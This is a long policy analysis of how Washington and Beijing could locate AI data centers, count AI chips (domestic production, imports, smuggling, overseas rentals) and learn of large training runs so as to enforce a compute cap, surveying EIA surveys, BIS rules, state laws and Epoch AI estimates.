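An American developer deals mostly with local and state officials. The county or city approves the land use and the building, and the utility decides whether and when it can supply 230 megawatts. A state or local agency issues the air permit for backup generators. Full backup would take about 90 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each, all listed in the permit. Air permits are public, so they are some of the best American evidence on the size of a site. They are also useful when a developer generates its own power with gas turbines, because the utility's records would then understate the site's size.

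Much of the rest is private. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, says that contracts between utilities and data centers are often confidential and that local officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Federal law doesn't require anyone to combine the local records. Private firms have come closest to doing so, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that they maintain data sets with direct or proxy information on data centers. A federal official who needed the information quickly would probably start by buying one of these data sets.

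Without a common record, even total electricity use is uncertain. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centers will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028. Maksimov argues that demand is growing faster than grid planners and policymakers can track it.

Utilities also receive requests for data centers that nobody will build. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures to discourage such requests. A list of planned connections is therefore a poor count of real sites, and so are China's project registrations, which include more than 100 data centers that developers later abandoned. In October 2026 the Energy Department told federal regulators that it would be useful to track continuously whether projects open, shrink, are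 delayed or are canceled, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department was mainly concerned with who pays for new power plants, but an official enforcing a cap would want the same information.

### Washington's attempts at a register

In 2021, the EIA reported on a pilot study of energy use in data centers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In March 2026, it announced three voluntary pilot studies, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center, so a company with ten sites in Texas could cooperate fully while describing only one.

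The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, cooling, the age and size of the building, and servers. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said it would also ask about power generated on site, but that each data center would get only some of the questions. EIA promised to run a second round of pilots in at least three more states and to finish them all by September 30. A mandatory national survey would follow.

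The next step is a survey that the EIA proposed on November 27, although the notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. The survey would cover about 1,400 data centers, a quarter of those that Stanford HAI counts in the country. Each response should take a little under nine hours. According to Voltgrid News, the public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office. The Congressional Research Service says this approval process takes months.

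Confidentiality is the greater difficulty for a cap. The EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 law that generally prevents agencies from using information a company gives for statistics to regulate or prosecute it. Even if the EIA had the location and power use of all 1,400 data centers, BIS might be unable to use the list to enforce a limit. Congress would have to change the law or create a separate reporting duty.

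Power companies may provide a second source. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026) describes the act mainly as a permitting overhaul. According to 商傳媒, the act also directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already have to complete each year. This would let the EIA compare what utilities report with what data centers report about themselves.

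The act should also make utilities' lists of planned sites more reliable. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), the new rules require a utility to get financial guarantees or other funding from a data center's operator before building infrastructure for it. A developer would have to commit money to a request, which makes it expensive to ask five utilities for power and use only one.

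The grid operators have moved faster because they worry about blackouts. In July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, proposed a registry of large users. Those users could lose power during shortages, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). Federal energy regulators have since approved the 50-megawatt registry, which would include the 230-megawatt site if the site were in PJM's territory and drew grid power.

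A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán would go further by requiring every AI data center above 50 megawatts, wherever it is, to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that the bill counts connected facilities together, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by dividing one campus into five parts of 46 megawatts. The EPA would publish the reports except for confidential business information. It could impose a penalty if a report were six months late, though the bill doesn't specify how large.

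The bill covers environmental effects, so it would identify large AI sites and their operators but provide little information about their chips. Beyer introduced it in June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. It has a better chance in the House after Democrats take control in January, but it would still need approval from the Senate and the president.

### What satellites add

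Outside researchers have no access to energy reviews or utility contracts, so Epoch AI's work on Horinger suggests the minimum that a government should be able to find out. Cottier and Bye started with commercial satellite images of three zones in Inner Mongolia. The buildings in all three are nearly identical, but the researchers excluded the northern zone because it has few cooling towers and AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on the other buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could use. Their estimate for four buildings was 286 megawatts.

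Epoch AI next had to work out whether the buildings were running. One satellite image appeared to show water vapor rising from a cooling tower. In another, tower fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. The fourth building showed no activity, but a local government had announced the filing of its completion papers around September 23. Epoch AI allowed another three months to install the servers. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks would be occupied, the reported rate for the area, which reduces 286 megawatts to the 216 it expects by late December.

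The images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave them the figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the owner had filled a building with smuggled Nvidia chips, the roof would have looked much the same. Beijing can send an inspector, who could identify the chips in an afternoon.

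Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. None of the three comes near the 290,000 H100-equivalents needed to reach 10^27 operations in 100 days. Unless the search missed a much larger site, a Chinese developer would have to connect several sites or train for far longer to reach that total.

### Which government can find the sites

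Beijing has a better view of its data center sites than Washington does. It gets notice before construction, its offices report upward within a single government, and more than half of its reported AI capacity is already on a monitoring platform. The United States has good records of the same kinds of facts, but they are scattered among counties, states and utilities, and most of Washington's plans to collect them are only months old.

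Beijing's advantage is modest for a 230-megawatt site. It is too large to hide from satellites, and U.S. federal officials could confirm it within weeks by calling the utility or reading the air permit. The advantage is greater for sites between about 10 and 50 megawatts. A site in that range could hold modern Nvidia chips equivalent to as many as 60,000 H100s and still fall below the thresholds of the grid roster and the Beyer-Barragán bill. In China, officials would learn of it through the energy review before construction.

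Either government could still miss a site, and the most useful warnings come from comparing records that different people produce. One check compares chips sold with chips located. Horinger had used about 11% of all Ascend 910Cs by August 2026, so if all known sites accounted for only half of the 910Cs sold, the rest would need an explanation. Another check compares electricity records with operators' declarations. In the United States, a site would be worth visiting if it appeared as a large customer on a utility's form but not in the EIA's survey, or if it had an air permit for dozens of turbines but no data center operator had reported the address. In either country, a building registered as an ordinary warehouse would be suspicious if it had dense new cooling equipment.

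The obvious place to start looking in China is the capacity that officials have counted but not connected to the platform. This capacity appears to have grown from about 510 exaflops in March 2026 to 1,000 in July. The July total is roughly a million H100-equivalents, enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^27 operations each if a developer could bring the chips together.

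## Counting the chips: sales, imports, smuggling and rented capacity abroad

No government can inspect every building, so a national count of AI chips has to start with records of how the chips reached their owners. Chinese companies get AI compute in four ways: they buy Chinese-made chips, import foreign ones legally, buy smuggled ones, or rent capacity in other countries.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates each of these separately. Its total in spring 2026 was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article independently reached almost the same number by starting from what Chinese models need for training and serving customers. About a million of the 2.8 million are outside China. The remaining 1.8 million are close to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's customs-based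 share implies. The table adds the higher smuggling estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Can Beijing count them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Yes, through a few manufacturers |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes, through customs and importers |
| Smuggled, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Partly |
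| Smuggled, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Partly |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Only by asking the companies that rent them |

### Chips made in China

Huawei supplied almost four-fifths of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba has sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent in total to only 70,500 H100s. Beijing can ask each company how many chips it sold and to whom.

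It can also check the answers against records from the companies' suppliers. Huawei increasingly relies on one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, for its processors. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An official with SMIC's production records could therefore forecast much of Huawei's output well before the chips reached a data center.

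Outsiders don't have those records, and their estimates have differed by a factor of two. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now believes Huawei made about that many. For 2026, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips alone, while Epoch AI expects 430,000.

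Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip production by adding up the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, that Huawei can get from each source, because a shortage of this memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

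Even Beijing might have had trouble reconciling the records for 2025. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korean suppliers, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei smuggled some of its parts. SMIC's records would not account for chips made with TSMC silicon, and Huawei has good reason to keep its illicit suppliers secret. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of these parts to run out in 2026, so the problem should shrink.

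Counting chips is also easier than measuring compute. Much of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-made chips comes from converting them to H100-equivalents. Beijing could settle that by testing a few chips of each model.

### Legal imports

Both governments can count legal imports fairly well. Nvidia sold most of them, and nearly half of the compute came from about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy US export rules. ChinaTalk's estimate is least certain for the A100s that Chinese companies bought before October 2022, when they needed no license and Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

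In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips. That would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^27 operations. Each license would also give Washington a record of the buyer.

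Those records exist only if the sales go ahead. Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Anyone who imports chips legally has to deal with both governments, so neither government has to rely on the other's figures.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

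Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first tracks chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is equivalent to 530,000 H100s.

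The second method is based on the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, perhaps 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gives an estimate of 700,000, and combining the two methods gives 660,000.

The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because both depend heavily on investigative journalism and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The detection rate also comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

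A single case can change smuggling estimates a lot. In March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) described an indictment of three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers. This case raised ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

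The Super Micro case and a second case, involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 250,000 of Epoch AI's total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs may not all have gone to China, but the case shows that a supplier can count chips after selling them.

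### Does Beijing know about the smuggled chips?

The mismatch in trade records that Juniewicz found gives a rough idea of how many smuggled chips Chinese customs has seen. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion. At the price per unit of compute in the Super Micro case, that would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27% of Epoch AI's central estimate. If the declared values include a smuggler's markup of 50% to 100%, the number would be roughly 90,000 to 120,000.

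Other parts of the state have bought restricted chips themselves. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find purchases by universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. That number is tiny, but it includes only chips named in the documents. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, reports that dealers advertise restricted chips on their websites and in catalogs. Selling them is legal in China, according to Epoch AI.

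So Beijing is very likely aware of smuggling on this scale, but it is much less certain that it has a usable count. A customs entry for a server may not identify the chips inside it, and the universities bought their chips through uncredentialed companies as part of much larger contracts. False labels would make counting even harder. Malaysian officials recently intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Some chips also leave China again. WireScreen found Chinese companies offering to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

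The official totals don't show whether smuggled chips are included. The total for the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for Chinese-made chips and legal imports add up to about 1.4 million, and smuggled chips would raise that to between 1.8 and 2 million. The official total falls between the estimates with and without smuggled chips, so it could include some of them or none.

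Beijing also has a reason not to compile a list of smuggled chips, because if a register with serial numbers leaked, American prosecutors could trace each chip back to its first buyer. Most likely, many Chinese offices know about some smuggled chips, and nobody has had much reason to combine their records.

Beijing could probably learn about most of the large holdings within a few months by asking. The owners have little to fear from Beijing today, and they need electricity and buildings that local officials already know about. But a cap would give any company that wanted to exceed it a new reason to hide chips from Beijing, and smuggled chips would be the easiest to hide because no manufacturer or importer had reported them.

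### Capacity rented abroad

Renting is probably the largest gap in Beijing's records. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents includes clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, and capacity in American, European and other Asian data centers. A ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest variable in the estimate. ChinaTalk built ranges from tender documents and press reports, then added a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. It asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

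The delay in sending data over long distances seems a weaker obstacle to large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for such runs because of that delay, but chips in a Malaysian cluster mostly need to communicate with each other, and an extra fraction of a second before a progress report reaches Beijing matters little. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, describes engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained models on rented Nvidia servers. A better reason for doubt is that the million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites, most of them probably too small for a frontier run.

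Beijing's energy reviews and monitoring platform don't extend to Johor. Beijing can demand that ByteDance report what it rents there, and ByteDance has too much to lose in China to refuse lightly. But Beijing couldn't easily check the report, since the landlord, the chips and the electricity meter are all in another country.

Evidence from finished models may help a little. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs in Chinese models that developers had used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Such signs could identify the type of chip, but probably not whether it was smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

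### American sales records

The United States has fewer hidden chips than China and much better private records. Nvidia and the other suppliers know what they ship and to whom, and the five largest owners of AI chips each need an inventory to run their data centers. Washington doesn't collect these records, because domestic sales need no export license.

Public accounts are a poor substitute, because Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip. Epoch AI converts revenue into chip counts by estimating prices and each chip model's share. Nvidia reported $111 billion of compute revenue for the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year, through October 2025. The 116,000 GB300s in the 10^27 example would cost about $4.6 billion at $40,000 each, or 4% of that revenue. An outsider could easily miss an order of that size by misjudging the average price.

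Some chips never appear as sales to an outside customer, including many of the TPUs that Google designs and uses itself. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. A register based only on Nvidia's customers would miss all of these TPUs, so Washington would also have to ask Broadcom and the companies that design chips for their own use.

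Even a supplier's records may name only the first buyer. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the company buying the servers could not have stored or used most of them. Domestic buyers have less reason to use a front company today, but a developer trying to evade a cap could use one. Washington would need to know the delivery addresses and be told whenever chips were moved or resold.

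### The November 2026 rule

BIS has much more power over chips that leave the country. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and extends this power to computing that Chinese companies rent. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips from someone else, even though sending the same chips to its overseas subsidiary required a license. BIS confirmed that license requirement in guidance on May 31, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

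The new rule requires a license when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to reexports and to transfers within a foreign country. If a data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must get a license at that point. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

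Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure in US export rules that adjusts for the bit length of the numbers processed. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or 300 GB300s. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would take about a century to reach 10^27 operations. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centers networked into one system, so a provider can't avoid it by dividing a large job among them.

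A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and it can add others. C4ADS also traced diverted chips through India, which is not one of the five.

Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country license requirement if the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports to BIS. The supplier of the chips must file the report, not the American cloud company that receives them. Oracle, for example, could receive chips in Malaysia without the license otherwise required for that country. If it rented more than the threshold amount to ByteDance, Oracle or its supplier would still need a license for that use.

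The rule should give BIS three kinds of information:

- License applications should identify data centers with large Chinese customers and the chips those customers would use.
- Supplier reports should show which American companies are receiving chips in the five countries.
- Exporters and data centers must investigate who owns and controls their customers, and BIS could ask for the results.

This would fill much of the gap that ChinaTalk complained about, though probably not all of it. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, and companies such as ByteDance run very large ones. An exempt cluster might have the same chips as one that needs a license. The main requirement also depends on what the exporter knows, and a front company would lie to the exporter.

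Under the rule, a Malaysian company buying a few racks of GB300s must apply to BIS, but an American company can buy 116,000 GB300s for a site in Texas without filing anything with the agency. The new requirement also appears not to cover a Chinese company renting chips in Texas, because it applies to exports and to transfers abroad.

### How many chips could go uncounted?

The 290,000 H100-equivalents in the 10^27 example equal about a fifth of the total for Chinese-made chips and legal imports. Beijing is unlikely to overlook that large a share if it checks manufacturers' and importers' records.

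Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. If Beijing had recorded none of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, the unrecorded chips would be enough for two runs at once. Beijing would have to find at least 370,000 of them, or 56%, to rule out even one run. The 180,000 that Chinese customs may have seen arriving from Malaysia are about half that number. If the true total is 1.6 million, Beijing would have to find 82%.

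These figures overstate the danger of a secret run, because one developer would have to gather and connect 44% of all the smuggled compute. Even the chips in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases together would fall short. But if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, it would need only 145,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as in the Super Micro case alone. Training for 200 days would halve that again, to about 72,500. Beijing would learn more from searching for single holdings above 70,000 H100-equivalents than from improving its estimate of the national total.

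The computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad could support three training runs of 10^27 FLOP if it were in the right places. A count of chips inside China would miss all of it. Washington may soon know more than Beijing about this rented capacity, at least where the chips are American.

In the United States, the tolerance is tighter than the 2.4% calculated earlier, which was based on a stock of about 12 million H100-equivalents. If three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output stays in the country, the stock will approach 30 million, and the 290,000 needed for one run will be only 1% of it. Asking the five largest owners would not be enough, because companies other than those five and the Chinese firms held roughly 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, enough for 14 runs. xAI alone had about 660,000.

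Washington could close most of this gap by requiring Nvidia, Broadcom and the other suppliers to report every delivery, but the reports would have to be frequent. At the 2026 rate, Nvidia produces 290,000 H100-equivalents in less than five days. With monthly reports, enough new chips for about five such runs could reach American data centers before Washington heard about any of them.

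## What American developers must tell Washington about training runs

No federal law requires an American developer to tell Washington about a training run, however large. An executive order required this for almost 15 months, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of what developers disclose today goes to state officials, investors or European regulators, and very little of it concerns compute. Washington could still demand the information under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense. But the relevant part of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026.

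### The 2023 order and the first survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In Section 4.2, he directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of reports. Companies developing powerful models, or planning to, had to describe their training activities, their safety test results and how they protected each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a large cluster had to report its location and computing power. Together, the reports would have covered at least part of each of the four layers of visibility.

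The order's main thresholds were 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, but it set a lower training threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which are general models with at least tens of billions of weights that are very good at something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such use.

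BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. It chose the recipients from companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. That works when developers are few and well known. A company training in secret would not have received the survey, and a company that owned a huge cluster but trained no models probably would not have either.

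### The proposed rule, step by step

In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the one-time survey with regular reports. The process, as BIS set it out in the Federal Register (2024), had four steps:

1. On January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 of each year, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months.
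2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

The notices would have gone to an ordinary email address. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it.

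BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Clusters of H100s would still have counted, since they usually have a 400-gigabit link for each chip, but many older clusters with 200-gigabit links would not have. BIS also dropped the 2023 order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so several buildings with fast enough links between them could count as one cluster.

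The rule defined fairly carefully how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the industry convention, and it excluded sparsity from a cluster's rated speed. But it didn't adjust for the bit length of the numbers. Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 25,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 16-bit, but only about 5,700 at 8-bit. This is mostly harmless in a reporting rule, because the rule then covers more clusters.

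The rule defined training broadly, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, it did not specify whether a developer had to add up the compute used in successive stages of training one model, which left a loophole for splitting a large run into two smaller ones.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which is more than 300 hours per company if there are 15. A response to the EIA's proposed survey of data centers, by comparison, would take about nine hours.

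### What the reports would have revealed

The six-month forecast was the most useful part for enforcing a cap, because a government can prevent a training run only if it learns of the run before it starts. Large runs take enough planning that developers should usually know about them six months ahead. Clusters take longer to build, so BIS should have learned of most new ones well before they opened.

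The forecast would have been much less useful when plans changed. Suppose a developer decided on January 20 to begin a 100-day run to 10^27 operations on January 25. A reporting date had just passed, so BIS would first learn of the run on April 15, when it was 80% complete. If BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would be due on May 15, ten days after the run finished. A run on Colossus 2, which could reach 10^27 operations in 19 days, could start and finish between two notices.

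The rule also left open how much BIS would learn about compute. The questions had to cover training activities, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests. BIS could have asked for a run's expected number of operations, but the rule did not require it to. The required topics also left out the location and computing power of clusters, although the executive order required companies to report both. From a notice alone, BIS would have learned only that a run was above 10^26 operations, so it could not have distinguished a run at twice the reporting threshold from one at twice a cap of 10^27.

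A company that had never sent a notice would not have had to confirm that it had nothing to report, so BIS couldn't have distinguished a company with no large runs from one that was hiding them. The seven quarters of confirmations would have helped only with companies that had already sent one. Each false confirmation from those companies would have been a new lie to a federal agency, which is a crime.

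All this was reasonable for the rule's stated purpose of studying an industry. To enforce a cap, Washington would need developers to report changes of plan within days and provide a running total of the compute used in each large run.

### Foreign customers of American clouds

The reporting duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organized under American law, along with their foreign branches. A Chinese company's American subsidiary would have had to report its own training runs. If the parent company in Beijing had rented chips in Texas directly, the cluster's American owner would have had to report the cluster, but nobody would have had to report what the parent was training on it.

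A separate BIS proposal from January 2024 was meant to fill this gap. It would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's purchase could let it train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. BIS did not finalize the proposal before Biden left office.

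Unlike the November 2026 rule on remote access, the proposal would have covered renting inside the United States and required a report instead of a license. Part of its legal basis survives, because the identity checks come from an order that Trump signed in January 2021. The reports on AI training came from Biden's order.

### How the system ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's orders. Some papers attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The later order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to undo whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

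It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposed rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted, though its copy of the text dates from November 2024. The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, doesn't include the rule. This is weak evidence that the rule is still pending, since the report may leave out withdrawn proposals. Either way, BIS never finalized the rule, the order behind it has been revoked, and a future administration would probably have to propose it again.

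It is also unclear whether BIS still has the survey answers from 2024, but they would be of little use for counting compute today. If the American stock of AI compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, more than 90% of it has been added since BIS sent the survey.

### What developers disclose now

Several other channels have appeared since then or outlasted the order. The table shows whether each requires a developer to disclose a model's training compute.

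| Channel | Who receives the information | Is a compute figure required? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public and a state emergency office | No | When a model is released, plus regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and a state financial regulator | No | From January 2027 |
| June 2026 voluntary framework | Federal government | Unknown, because the text is not public | Up to 30 days before release |
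| Testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI center | Federal government | None made public | Before and after release |
| Securities filings | Investors and the federal securities regulator | No | Quarterly |
| Companies' reports on their models | The public | No | Usually at release |
| The EU's AI Act | European Commission | Yes | Notice within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, details on request |

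### State laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, which closes the loophole in the BIS proposal. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the main duties. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

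Developers do not have to disclose in any of these documents how many operations a model took, which chips they used or where the chips were. A developer that publishes a report under the law implies that it has passed 10^26 operations, but this adds little to what is known about companies whose largest models may have used ten times as much.

The revenue test also leaves a gap. If an hour on a GB300 costs $4, the 10^27 run costs about $1.1 billion. A startup with rich investors and almost no sales could pay for that and still face only the law's lighter duties.

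A California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, dropped that requirement, so no California law makes cluster operators report on the developers who use their clusters.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it closely follows the California law and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, versus 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. But a training run isn't an incident if nothing goes wrong, so the shorter deadline would not help the state learn sooner about a run that exceeded a cap.

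Washington is also unlikely to build on the state systems, for example by asking California to add questions about compute. The Trump administration considers state AI laws a burden on the industry, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### The voluntary framework and testing agreements

An executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the framework's text, so outsiders can't rule out that it includes questions about developers' training compute.

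Even if it does, the timing is bad for a cap. By the time a model is 30 days from release, its developer has finished the main training run and most of the work that follows, so officials could learn that the developer had broken the cap but couldn't stop it. A model that a company keeps for its own use might never enter the process.

"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on developers. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and other developers will have noticed. If officials asked informally for compute figures, most companies would probably provide them. Those figures would still be a poor basis for enforcement, because no rule defines what a company must count, and a company may face no penalty for omissions.

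The older arrangement dates from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are about what the models can do. A skilled evaluator could estimate a model's training compute from its performance, as Epoch AI does, but could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The center has a small budget and could not do much better without the companies' help.

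Unlike BIS, the center has regular contact with the people who train the models. If an official needed to know this week whether a company was in the middle of a large run, calling the center might be the fastest way to find out.

### Filings and companies' own publications

Listed companies must tell investors about anything that could affect the share price, but a training run is often too small to qualify. The $1.1 billion run would cost less than 0.2% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend in a year. One of them could do the run without mentioning it in its accounts, and nobody would consider this misleading.

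Company filings reveal more about who will rent compute than about what they will use it for. In September 2025, Oracle reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, several times the figure from a year earlier, and journalists soon traced about $300 billion of it to OpenAI. But the contract covered several years and could have paid for training, experiments or serving customers, so it did not indicate how large OpenAI's next training run would be.

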